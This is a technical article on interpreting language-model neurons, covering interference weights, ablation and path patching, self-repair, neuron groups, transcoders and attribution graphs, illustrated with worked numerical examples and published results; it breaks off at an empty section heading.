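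The feature's direct weight from the line-break token is positive but small. Its strongest negative weights come from other whitespace tokens, which are among the inputs that affect it most. Attention brings similar evidence of code to line breaks and to other whitespace. Because of the negative weights, the feature needs far more of this evidence to activate on other whitespace, so it responds mainly to line breaks. Looking only at the large positive weights would miss both the attention and the inhibition.

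### How much of the model is interference

To see whether these examples were typical, Turner and colleagues sampled 1,111 weights across the range of effectiveness. Weights with very low effectiveness barely affected the loss. In the middle of the range, helpful and harmful weights were mixed. At the top, all were helpful, and in every family the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Raw weight size separated helpful weights from harmful ones much less consistently.

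They then deleted weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The full model has a loss of 3.38 nats.

| Share of virtual weights deleted | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

A rise of 0.01 in loss lowers the probability of the correct token by about 1% of its value on average, so most of the virtual weights are dispensable. Deleting the smallest weights instead hurt performance more at every level of deletion. But the remaining 15% of the 331 million weights is still about 50 million. Performance was much worse with only 1% left, which is roughly as many weights as the original model has parameters.

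A better measure of effectiveness probably wouldn't reduce the number much further. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average and 12.7% had no effect. Even among weights whose sign was statistically clear, tens of percent were helpful. A simplified model that has to keep every helpful weight will be much larger than the original.

But most of these weights help very little. Turner and colleagues estimate that the most helpful 2.43% of all weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and that 13.6% account for 99%. Even 2.43% is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original. These estimates add up the effects of removing single weights, so they are open to Arora and colleagues' objection about interactions. Nobody has built a model with only the top 2.43% of weights, because finding them would require measuring the helpfulness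 of all 331 million.

Turner and colleagues conclude that removing interference isn't enough to make the model readable, and that the units also need to change. For example, a transformer might follow a simple rule about parts of speech that takes thousands of weights to express token by token. Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that several of their transcoder features respond to unrelated things.

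### What applies to ordinary neurons

None of these experiments measured interference between two MLP neurons in a transformer. Turner and colleagues' model has only one MLP layer, so no MLP neuron feeds into another. We have to infer how such interference behaves in a model like GPT-2 XL.

The main reason to expect interference among GPT-2 XL's connection weights is that they also far outnumber the parameters they depend on. One advantage of neurons over learned features is that the connection weights between them belong to the model itself. As Shi and colleagues point out, a weight between two transcoder features is a property of the transcoder, and describes the model only as far as the transcoder imitates it well.

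On the other hand, neurons are more often polysemantic, which makes it harder to tell whether a connection is interference. Suppose an upstream neuron responds to surnames and to computer code, and a downstream neuron responds to family histories. The weight between them may be useful when the text contains a surname and harmful when it contains code. A single score for the connection averages the two cases, so an investigator could wrongly discard the connection or miss the harm it sometimes does.

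Co-activation is also harder to define for neurons. A transcoder feature is exactly zero on most tokens, while a GELU neuron almost never is, so the investigator has to choose a level above which a neuron counts as active. A better option is to adapt Turner and colleagues' calculation for weights into features. If an upstream neuron contributes *t* to the downstream pre-activation at some token, its effect on the downstream activation there is

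*g*(pre-activation) − *g*(pre-activation − *t*)

where *g* is the nonlinearity. Averaging the size of this difference over many tokens gives a score that includes inhibition. Take the earlier "court" neuron with a bias of −1.5, on a text about a tennis player's lawsuit. The word "court", the legal text and the sport together give a pre-activation of −0.7, so with a ReLU the neuron is inactive. Without the sport input of −1.0, it would have an activation of 0.3. The score counts this difference, while a co-activation measure gives zero.

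The score would also exclude the knitting neuron if the downstream neuron stays inactive with or without it. Knittel and Pfister's relevance score might not, because it measures variation in the pre-activation even when the activation never changes. But a score based on activation shows only that the connection has an effect. Whether the effect is helpful depends on how the downstream neuron changes the model's predictions, and measuring that for a pair of neurons requires running the rest of the model.

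### Whether safety researchers can ignore interference

Olah and colleagues think that alignment researchers, who want to know whether a model's aims match its developers' intentions, can probably ignore interference weights, or at least treat them as much less important than real ones. They reason that interference is noise that training would remove if possible, so it is unlikely to be part of anything the model has learned to do. But they aren't fully convinced, and write that the claim needs serious scrutiny. They also suspect that our ability to understand a whole model from its weights may depend on whether the claim is true.

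Turner and colleagues' results give the claim some support. In their random sample, the total harm from harmful weights was only about 8% of the total benefit from helpful ones, and the weights with the largest effects were all helpful. A weight counts as helpful here if it improves text prediction, whether or not the behaviour it supports is desirable. If a model had learned a dangerous behaviour because it improved its predictions, the weights behind that behaviour would count as helpful and would still be visible after interference was removed.

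These are averages over text similar to the training data. A dangerous failure might occur only on unusual inputs, where features that were never active together in the sample are active together. Someone could also design such inputs, and Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one reason such attacks work. In the three-feature example, the weights of −0.5 hardly ever matter if each feature is active 2% of the time. But on an input with all three features, they erase every copy, while a description of the network without those weights would predict three perfect copies.

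## Testing an explanation by intervention

An explanation can sound convincing even if it uses a wrong label, overlooks an attention head or relies on an interference weight. Interventions, which change activations in the running model, help show whether the explanation is true.

### Four tests

For an upstream neuron and a downstream neuron, each of these tests asks for more than the one before:

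1. The two neurons are active on the same inputs.
2. Removing only the upstream neuron's direct contribution changes the downstream neuron as predicted.
3. Removing the upstream neuron everywhere also changes it as predicted.
4. The change reaches the model's output.

An investigator can check whether the neurons are active together without intervening. If the connection weight is negative, though, they should rarely be active together. The investigator then needs texts on which the downstream neuron would be active if the upstream neuron did not inhibit it, such as the article about a tennis player's lawsuit.

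Removing the direct contribution means subtracting it from the downstream pre-activation, so with *Z* held fixed, the pre-activation must change by the expected amount. Ameisen and colleagues say the same of direct interactions between their learned features, which experiments are "nearly forced" to confirm when attention is fixed. The prediction about the activation can still fail. In a report of a legal trial, our "court" neuron has a pre-activation of 0.3. Removing the 0.8 from legal text lowers this to −0.5, so the neuron should become inactive. If a real neuron stays active, inputs missing from the explanation must be keeping it above its threshold.

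This experiment tests whether the legal input is necessary. To test whether it is sufficient, we add it to a report of a tennis match, where the neuron's pre-activation starts at −1.5. The pre-activation rises only to −0.7, so the neuron stays inactive until we also remove the sport input. The legal input is therefore necessary in the first text but not sufficient in the tennis report, and the explanation should predict both results.

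In the last test, the investigator removes the upstream neuron and records how the next-token probabilities change. Repeating this with the downstream neuron held at its original activation shows how much of the change passed through that neuron.

### Direct and total effects

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) defines total and direct effects using three components, where A affects B both directly and through C. If we change A and let everything after it respond, the change in B is A's total effect. If we change only the value that B receives from A, while C still receives the original value, the change in B is A's direct effect.

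Researchers measure direct effects in transformers with path patching, which replaces one component's output only where a chosen later component reads it. Ordinary patching can't distinguish a component that acts directly on another from one that acts through a third. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) notes that a transformer's residual stream provides a path around every intermediate component. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends starting with coarser interventions and ending with path patching to find out which components interact.

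Whether an effect counts as direct depends on what the researcher holds fixed. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) patches paths between attention heads and lets the MLPs recompute, so its direct effects include any that pass through an MLP. A connection weight corresponds to the strictest definition, in which every head and neuron between the two connected neurons stays fixed.

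The direct and total effects can differ greatly. Suppose a neuron for legal text has an activation of 2 and connects with a weight of 1.0 to a downstream neuron, whose bias is −1.0. A backup neuron between them has a bias of 2.4, an incoming weight of −0.9 from the legal neuron and an outgoing weight of 1.0 to the downstream neuron. All three use a ReLU, and we ignore normalisation.

| Intervention | From the legal neuron | From the backup neuron | Downstream pre-activation | Downstream activation |
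|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Remove the legal neuron's direct contribution | 0 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Remove the legal neuron everywhere | 0 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Remove the legal neuron's input to the backup neuron only | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The legal neuron supplies most of the downstream neuron's excitation, with a direct effect of 2.0 on the pre-activation. The legal neuron's total effect is only 0.2, because the backup neuron makes up for most of the loss when it is removed.

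*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) calculates a component's indirect effect by subtracting its direct effect from its total effect. Here, removing the legal neuron lowers the pre-activation by 2.0 directly but by only 0.2 in total, so the indirect path must raise it by 1.8, as the last row confirms. The subtraction doesn't work for the activation. The two separate interventions change it by −1.6 and +1.8, which sum to +0.2, but removing the legal neuron everywhere lowers it by 0.2. Comparing effects on the pre-activation is therefore safer.

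### What to replace the activation with

"Removing" a neuron means replacing its activation with something else, usually zero, its average over many texts, or its value on another text.

Setting a neuron's activation to zero removes its constant contribution as well as the part that varies. Neuron A in our ranking example adds about 6 to the downstream neuron's pre-activation on every text, so setting A to zero could stop the downstream neuron from activating on any text. Mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its average, keeps the constant part, but the average can be a value that the rest of the model never normally receives. For example, if a neuron's activation is 0 on half of all texts and 4 on the other half, mean ablation sets it to 2.

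A counterfactual replacement takes the activation from a matched text that differs only in the property of interest. This is usually the best way to test a specific explanation. The result depends on the pair of texts, so the investigator needs many pairs. Researchers also use resample ablation, which takes the activation from an unrelated text.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts all these choices on one scale. For a matched pair of texts, a dose of +1 is the neuron's normal activation on the text under test, −1 is its activation on the partner text, and 0 is halfway between. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement, 1 on the matching false one and 1.5 on average.

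| Replacement | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 |
| Value from the other statement | −1 | −1 |
| Average (1.5) | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Zero | −2 | +2 |

On the false statement, setting the neuron to zero doubles the signal that the experiment is supposed to remove. On the true statement, it pushes the activation well past the value that represents "false". Averaging the two results would mix opposite interventions. If a neuron's activation is nearly always close to zero, zero and its average activation are almost the same, so the choice between them matters less.

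### Evidence that models compensate

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and might teach a network to cope with losing them.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads on ordinary text, mainly by resample ablation. In their example, a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, so the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. They found such compensation in several families of models, especially for heads in later layers, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, the prediction improved when they removed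 a head that had been helping.

Part of the compensation comes from the final normalisation. If *Z* is the original denominator and *Z*′ the one after the removal, and the head's new direct effect is about zero, then

change in logit ≈ (*Z*/*Z*′ − 1) × original logit − (*Z*/*Z*′) × original direct effect

If the original logit is 10, the direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% change in the ratio offsets almost 40% of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism may account for 30% of the compensation they measured.

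This effect depends on what replaces the head's output. In Pythia-160M, the denominator was measured for one head on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. It fell on 100% of those tokens when the output was replaced with zero, 98.75% when it was replaced with the average, and 90.66% when it was replaced with a value from another text. For another head, in the last layer, replacing the output with zero sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been promoting that token.

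Some of the remaining compensation comes from a small set of MLP neurons that normally erase part of what earlier components write, but erase less when the head is removed. Different neurons do this on different prompts, and Rushing and Nanda concluded that compensation probably has no single explanation.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating units already oppose the upstream neuron before anyone intervenes, so removing the neuron releases that opposition. They studied true-or-false judgements in four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried slightly more than half of the preference for the right answer.

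They then varied the dose of the core neurons and measured how much later units contributed to the answer. The units included MLP neurons and directions from attention heads' weights. Of the 81 units that the core could reach, 68 responded reliably, and their contributions changed roughly linearly between doses of −1 and +1. Of these, 52 opposed the core and 16 passed its signal on. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 2.1 in the unmodified model, but raised it by up to 3.9 once they reversed the core's signal strongly enough.

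This experiment is also some of the most direct evidence that connection weights predict the results of interventions. Ahmad and colleagues took the cosine between each core neuron's output vector and the weights with which a later unit reads the stream, and compared it with the cosines for 2,000 random readers in the same layer. The resulting score had a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.82 with the strength of the unit's response, depending on the model. But it doesn't predict the sign of the response. It was also about as strongly correlated with the size of the unit's contribution in the unmodified model, so it may partly just identify units that matter for the task.

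Their claim of a single explanation goes further than the evidence. They chose the later units because those units' output vectors promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, and tested only this task and one in GPT-2 small. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate, but the two experiments used different texts and removed different kinds of components. Still, for a particular pair of neurons, it makes sense to look for intermediate neurons with large connection weights to both before removing anything. In our example, the weights of −0.9 and 1.0 are enough to predict the compensation.

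### A circuit for subject-verb agreement

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, applied many of these tests to a real task, subject-verb agreement. A model should predict "is" rather than "are" after "The key to the cabinet", and the reverse after "The keys to the cabinet". The researchers followed this ability through the training of Pythia-1B and ten versions of Pythia-410M, using 400 sentence pairs to find the relevant neurons and 192 others to test them.

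Their main measure is the agreement gap, the logarithm of the correct verb's probability divided by the wrong verb's. It averages 3.48 in the fully trained Pythia-1B, which means that the correct verb is typically about 32 times as probable. For a group of neurons and heads, they define

necessity = (*G* − *G*ₘₑₐₙ) / *G*

sufficiency = (*G* − *G*ₛwₐₚ) / (*G* − *G*ₒₜₕₑᵣ)

Here *G* is the normal gap, *G*ₘₑₐₙ is the gap after mean ablation of the group, and *G*ₛwₐₚ is the gap after replacing the group's activations with those from the other sentence. *G*ₒₜₕₑᵣ is the gap on the other sentence, with the two verbs in the same order, so it is negative. A sufficiency of 100% means that swapping the group has the same effect as changing the subject from singular to plural.

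Testing every neuron separately would be slow, so Yao and colleagues first scored them with a method that Aryaman Arora, Zhengxuan Wu and others had used to find circuits of MLP neurons. The score is the neuron's activation times the gradient of the agreement gap, which estimates how much the neuron contributes to the gap. They calculated the gradient in a simplified version of the model, in which attention weights and normalisation denominators are fixed and each GELU multiplies its input by a fixed number. One pass over 400 examples scored all the MLP neurons at one token position in about 40 seconds. They treated the scores only as hypotheses and tested them by intervention.

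As a check, they scored neurons in two ways. Direct scoring includes effects through attention but not through other MLP layers, while total scoring includes both. For each method, they added the 1,024 highest-scoring neurons to the relevant attention heads, then measured how much of the resulting gain came from the top 16.

| Training step | Scoring | Necessity with 1,024 neurons | Sufficiency with 1,024 neurons | Share of necessity gain from top 16 | Share of sufficiency gain from top 16 |
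|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Direct | 89.4% | 92.7% | 12.2% | 17.8% |
| 2,000 | Total | 88.8% | 92.5% | 10.8% | 16.2% |
| 143,000 | Direct | 97.6% | 98.7% | 51.7% | 64.6% |
| 143,000 | Total | 94.9% | 94.9% | 54.9% | 66.3% |

Early in training, hundreds of neurons contribute to the gain. By the end, 16 of them supply more than half of it under either direct or total scoring. Direct scoring undervalues neurons that act through later MLP layers, while total scoring can credit both an upstream neuron and the neuron that passes on its effect. The choice of method makes little difference here for a short list, since the two agree on 42 of the top 50 neurons in Pythia-1B, but they agree on only 356 of the top 1,024.

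Between step 2,000 and the end of Pythia-1B's training, the number of neurons at the subject needed for both necessity and sufficiency to reach 50% fell from about 555 to 31, and a different attention head took over moving most of the information from subject to verb. This reorganisation could not be seen in the model's behaviour, which was already 99.0% accurate at step 2,000 and 94.8% accurate at the end. An explanation of a neuron at one stage of training may therefore be wrong for a later version of the same model.

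For the final model, Yao and colleagues narrowed the circuit to 18 neurons and one head. Ten neurons at the subject respond to plural nouns, the head carries this information to the position before the verb, and eight neurons there affect the choice of verb. Mean ablation of the whole circuit reduces the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, a necessity of 78%. Swapping its activations changes the gap to −2.29, a sufficiency of 83%. Including all the MLP neurons in the same layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many, raises necessity to only 83% and sufficiency to only 88%.

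To find which head a neuron works through, they swapped the neuron's activation, then repeated the swap with one head's input from that position held fixed. Any effect that disappeared must have passed through that head. They also replaced the activations of all neurons outside the circuit, in the same layers and positions, with activations from other sentences. The gap stayed between 3.5 and 3.7 whether those sentences had singular or plural subjects, so the other neurons carry little information about grammatical number.

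Five of the eight neurons before the verb oppose the correct answer. Mean-ablating all five widens the gap by 24.7%. They resemble Ahmad and colleagues' counterweights, and a search for only helpful neurons would have missed them.

This is strong evidence about one task, but it doesn't test connection weights. Yao and colleagues found candidate neurons using gradients and by measuring how closely neurons' outputs aligned with a learned direction for number. They also added and removed candidates by hand, and say the procedure involved judgement calls. An investigator could apply the same tests to a list based on connection weights.

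### How well traced circuits predict interventions

Ameisen and colleagues tested a method closer to reading weights. Their attribution graphs connect the learned features that are active on one prompt. Each connection's strength is the upstream feature's activation times a weight that holds for that prompt. They summed the strengths of all the paths between two features to get an influence score, then ablated the upstream feature in the real model and measured the relative change in the downstream one. Over 20 prompts, the Spearman (rank) correlation between influence and effect was 0.72. Both measures ignore signs, so the result doesn't show how often the graph correctly predicted whether a feature would rise or fall.

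Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes in an 18-layer model and in the simplified version that the graphs describe. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised mean squared error of about 0.4. Over further layers the effects diverged considerably, more in size than in direction. The researchers suspect that holding the normalisation denominators fixed partly causes the errors in size. Multiplying connection weights along a chain of neurons also treats these denominators as fixed.

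All these figures concern learned features on single prompts, with attention held fixed, so they don't measure how accurate connection weights between ordinary neurons would be across many texts. The better-known case studies are also fairly lenient tests. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed groups of features together, chose the range of layers with the largest effect, and often had to push features to negative values to change the output.

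Direct effects are nearly guaranteed, so the informative predictions are about later effects. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, separate features represent the last digits and the rough size of the numbers. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 while keeping the same tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The experiments support separate paths for the last digit and the rough size, but the exact digits are harder to predict.

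### When an explanation fails a test

If swapping recorded activations changes the downstream neuron as predicted, but new texts written to fit the upstream neuron's label don't, the connection is real and the label is probably wrong. Ameisen and colleagues first mislabeled a feature that responds to adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. They thought it represented sums ending in 5, because such sums appeared after it activated in the texts they read.

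If the direct and total effects disagree, the explanation has probably missed a path. A large direct effect with a small total effect suggests compensation, while a small direct effect with a large total one suggests that the upstream neuron acts mainly through attention or another neuron. Holding the intermediate heads and neurons fixed one at a time can locate the path. If the downstream neuron stays active after every listed contribution is removed, the list is incomplete, which Knittel and Pfister's masking test can confirm.

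A large weight is probably interference when it changes the pre-activation but almost never the activation, or when it changes the activation but the model predicts text equally well or better without it. An improvement on one task doesn't establish this. Removing Yao and colleagues' five opposing neurons strengthens the model's preference for the correct verb, but those neurons may be useful on other texts. The investigator should measure the loss on varied text before dismissing a connection as interference.

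If an explanation passes on the original texts but fails on new ones, the original texts were probably unrepresentative. The agreement circuit worked on sentences from Wikipedia, with a sufficiency of 82%, and on subjects and verbs that Yao and colleagues hadn't used to find it. But when they added an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", its sufficiency fell to 42%. The model still strongly preferred the correct verb, so it must have relied on other components. Yao and colleagues suggest that the neurons before the verb may work only directly after a noun phrase, where every sentence in their original set had ended.

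## Replacing neurons with other units, or training models with few weights

Careful labels and interventions can't make an explanation readable if each upstream neuron responds to several unrelated things. Researchers have therefore tried describing models in other units, and training models whose neurons have far fewer connections. Both approaches take a lot of extra computation, and researchers disagree about whether neurons are hard enough to interpret to justify it.

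### The case for neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE learns to reproduce a vector inside the model from a small number of active features. It resembles a transcoder, except that its input and target are the same vector.

They tested how many units Llama 3.1 8B needs for subject-verb agreement in four kinds of sentence, such as those that begin "The secretaries near the cars". For each kind, they used 300 sentence pairs to score the units and 40 others for testing. They kept the highest-scoring units, mean-ablated the rest and measured the gap between the logits of the right verb and the wrong one:

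faithfulness = (gap with only the circuit − gap with no units) / (normal gap − gap with no units)

They also calculated this fraction after ablating the circuit and keeping everything else. A good circuit scores close to 1 on the first test and close to 0 on the second.

Neurons seemed to do poorly in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the entries of the vector that an MLP layer adds to the stream, rather than the neurons' activations. Those entries have no more meaning of their own than the stream's entries do. When Arora and colleagues used the activations instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

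Arora and colleagues closed the rest of the gap with SAEs by using a better score, RelP, which needs only one gradient calculation. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between two inputs. RelP multiplies a unit's activation by the gradient in a simplified model, as Yao and colleagues did for their agreement circuit. Gated neurons need an extra rule because their activation is the product of two factors. If the factors are 3 and 2, the gradient is 2 for the first and 3 for the second, so each gets a score of 6, and the scores add up to twice the activation. RelP halves the gradients, so each factor gets a score of 3 and the total equals the activation.

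With this method, roughly 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests. SAE features did no better. But the connections between the neurons were far less sparse. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness. Scoring connections by their direct effects worked better than including effects through other neurons. This supports the use of direct connections, although the direct-effect scores also include paths through attention heads.

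They then asked the instruction-tuned version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Answering takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The researchers used RelP to pick out 257 neurons, then chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Multiplying a group's activations by a suitable factor changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, for example, the model named the capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, they could change the top answer from the capital to the state by scaling a single "say a capital" neuron.

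This is good evidence that some neurons have a clear role in a step of reasoning, but weaker evidence that neurons in general are readable, because the researchers picked these 23 because of their descriptions and left out 234 others. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Why Anthropic found neurons worse

Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, found that transcoders substantially outperformed neurons on every measure they used, including how accurately the units reproduced the MLP layers' outputs and how interpretable they were. The two teams ran quite different comparisons:

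| | Arora and colleagues | Ameisen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative to neurons | SAE features | Transcoder features |
| Neurons they kept | Those with the highest scores on the task | Those with activations above a threshold |
| What replaced the others | Their average activations | Zero |
| Text | Sentences that test one grammatical rule | Varied text |
| Did a neuron have to be interpretable? | No | Indirectly, through the threshold |

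The threshold puts neurons at a disadvantage because it sets a neuron with a small but steady activation to zero, which removes the constant contribution that mean ablation would keep. Across thousands of neurons, this could make a large difference. Ameisen and colleagues used the threshold because stronger activations are easier to interpret. When they compared graphs of the model's computation, they set it at about the level where neurons were as interpretable as their smallest transcoders, which reduced the neurons' accuracy.

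Both results can be true. A model may need only 200 neurons to choose between "is" and "are", while thousands of others matter for its other predictions. A neuron may also have one clear role in subject-verb agreement and several unrelated roles elsewhere. Such a neuron would be useful in a circuit for one task but hard to label for all texts, and its connection weights apply to all texts.

Arora and colleagues object that Ameisen and colleagues never ran their gradient-based tracing on ordinary neurons. The comparison by Arora and colleagues has a similar gap, since they tested neurons against SAEs but not transcoders, although they did reproduce some transcoder findings in a different model. A fairer test would trace the same prompts in one model with both neurons and transcoders, then compare the size and readability of the results. Ameisen and colleagues accept that using the rest of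 their method with neurons can produce useful insights.

### Groups of neurons

If a model spreads a concept over several neurons, we can treat the group as the unit. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, found such groups by recording a layer's activations on many tokens and approximating them as a product of two smaller matrices:

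*A* ≈ *ZY*

Each column of *A* holds the activations of all the layer's neurons at one token. Each column of *Z* represents a group of neurons and lists how much each neuron contributes to it. The matrix *Y* gives the strength of each group at each token, and these strengths can't be negative. Shafran and colleagues also set all but the largest entries in each column of *Z* to zero, so that each group contains relatively few neurons.

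This fits well with connection weights. If a group contains neurons with shares *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on, and their connection weights to a later neuron are *k*₁, *k*₂ and so on, then

weight from the group = *z*₁*k*₁ + *z*₂*k*₂ + …

If a group has shares of 0.8 and 0.6 in two neurons with connection weights of 0.5 and −0.2, the group's connection weight is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−0.2) = 0.28. This calculation works only for upstream groups. A downstream group has no single vector of input weights, because each of its neurons applies its own nonlinearity.

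Shafran and colleagues extracted 100 to 400 groups per layer from GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o mini described each group from the tokens where it was strongest, and the researchers tested the descriptions on new sentences. More than three quarters of the groups matched sentences about the described concept better than they matched neutral sentences. The groups did about as well as features from large public SAEs, and better than SAEs with the same number of features and the same training text. They also beat the public SAEs at steering the model's writing towards a concept.

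The groups for different days of the week shared a core of neurons, and each also had a few of its own that promoted or suppressed particular days. This may explain why a single neuron labelled "days of the week" can fail for Thursday. It also means an upstream list could include a shared neuron but miss the ones that determine which day the model represents.

### How transcoders separate weights from activations

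Suppose an SAE finds a feature for Polish surnames just before an MLP layer and another feature just after it. An experiment on one text may show that the surname feature activates the later one. But the effect passes through thousands of neurons whose slopes depend on the text, so we can't tell from this experiment whether Polish surnames would have the same effect in another text, or whether English surnames would have it too.

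Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use this example to explain why they replaced MLP layers with transcoders. (Ge and colleagues published a closely related method in the same year.) A transcoder works in two steps:

1. Each feature takes the dot product of its encoder vector with the MLP layer's input, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. The result is the feature's activation.
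2. The transcoder multiplies each feature's decoder vector by its activation, then adds up the results and a constant vector.

Training adjusts all these vectors to reduce

squared difference from the real MLP output + λ × sum of the activations

The second term keeps most features at zero on any given token. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the copy less accurate.

A feature in one layer's transcoder then contributes this much to the pre-activation of a feature in a later layer:

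activation of the earlier feature × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

As with two neurons, only the activation depends on the text, and the same cautions about attention and interference apply. But the units at both ends are usually easier to label than neurons.

The fixed part can be informative on its own. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues took the dot product of its encoder vector with every token's starting vector. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which the researchers described as endings of European surnames, mostly Polish. So they could guess what the feature detects without running the model on any text. To explain a feature's activation on a particular text, they calculated the contributions from all earlier features, kept the largest and repeated the calculation for each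 of those.

They also tested whether transcoder features are as readable as SAE features. They looked at the texts that activated 50 random features of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which kind was which, and found a clear pattern for 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features. The sample is small, but the results show no sign that transcoders lose readability by replacing the layer's computation as well as its output.

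### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

Several layers may strengthen the same direction in turn, as enrichment neurons do. When each layer has its own transcoder, this appears as a chain of nearly identical features. For an analogy about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven features that all represented Copenhagen.

Their cross-layer transcoder avoids such chains. A feature reads the stream at one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one, with a different decoder vector for each. To get the virtual weight between two features, we add the earlier feature's decoder vectors for all the layers before the later feature reads the stream. We then take the dot product of this sum with the later feature's encoder vector. If the dot products for three layers are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, the virtual weight is 0.8. In the Copenhagen example,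 the seven features collapsed into features in the first layer.

These weights connect millions of features, so Ameisen and colleagues usually study a single prompt. They build an attribution graph as follows:

1. They run the model on the prompt and record the active features, the attention weights and the normalisation denominators.
2. They fix the attention weights and denominators at these values. They also add a correction at each layer and token for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce, so the simplified model gives exactly the same output on this prompt.
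3. They draw a graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the corrections and the likely next tokens. The strength of a connection is the source's activation times its weight, which adds up the direct path and any paths through attention heads.
4. They remove the nodes and connections with little influence on the output.

For example, an 18-layer research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the right letter in the right position, which in turn lead to a feature that promotes "DAG". "National" has little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the heads attend, an effect the graph leaves out.

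The last step makes the graph smaller but less complete. For another acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, where 1 would mean that features account for all the important inputs. Cutting the graph to 55 nodes reduced the score to 0.70. Even the smaller graphs take a lot of work to read, and the researchers combined similar features by hand.

Ameisen and colleagues also found that larger cross-layer transcoders tend to split a concept into very specific features. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all of them. Each feature may be interpretable, but explaining how the model produces "during" requires combining them. Neuron groups can help find broader concepts. Shafran and colleagues applied their method again to the groups it had found, and it combined groups for JavaScript and Python into one for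 programming.

### What reconstruction errors hide

The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, 30 million features gave an error of 21.7%. These errors build up from layer to layer. When the researchers ran the 18-layer model with the features in place of its MLP layers, and without corrections, its top prediction matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. (They had chosen prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident.)

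The corrections restore the output, but they are not interpretable, and the graph does not show where they come from. In one example graph, about 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt's tokens and the rest from corrections. With separate transcoders at each layer, the share from tokens was 37%.

Sometimes the corrections hide the whole explanation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude for malicious software, scrambling the letters and capitals in the request, and Claude refused. Nearly all the important nodes at the scrambled words were corrections, so the researchers couldn't trace what triggered the refusal. This is a serious weakness for safety work, where unusual inputs matter most. Ordinary neurons need no corrections, because their outputs plus a constant add up exactly to the MLP layer's output.

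A transcoder can also reproduce the model's output through different steps from the ones the model uses. In the separate-layer graph for the Copenhagen analogy, features for Copenhagen activated a feature for Denmark, and the two kinds then reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this exchange. If the exchange does happen in the original model, the cross-layer graph is shorter and easier to read but wrong about the steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy model of logical operations where the true circuit is known. Cross-layer transcoders can replace a circuit that has several steps with a sum of one-step circuits that behaves the same way.

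### Training a model with few weights

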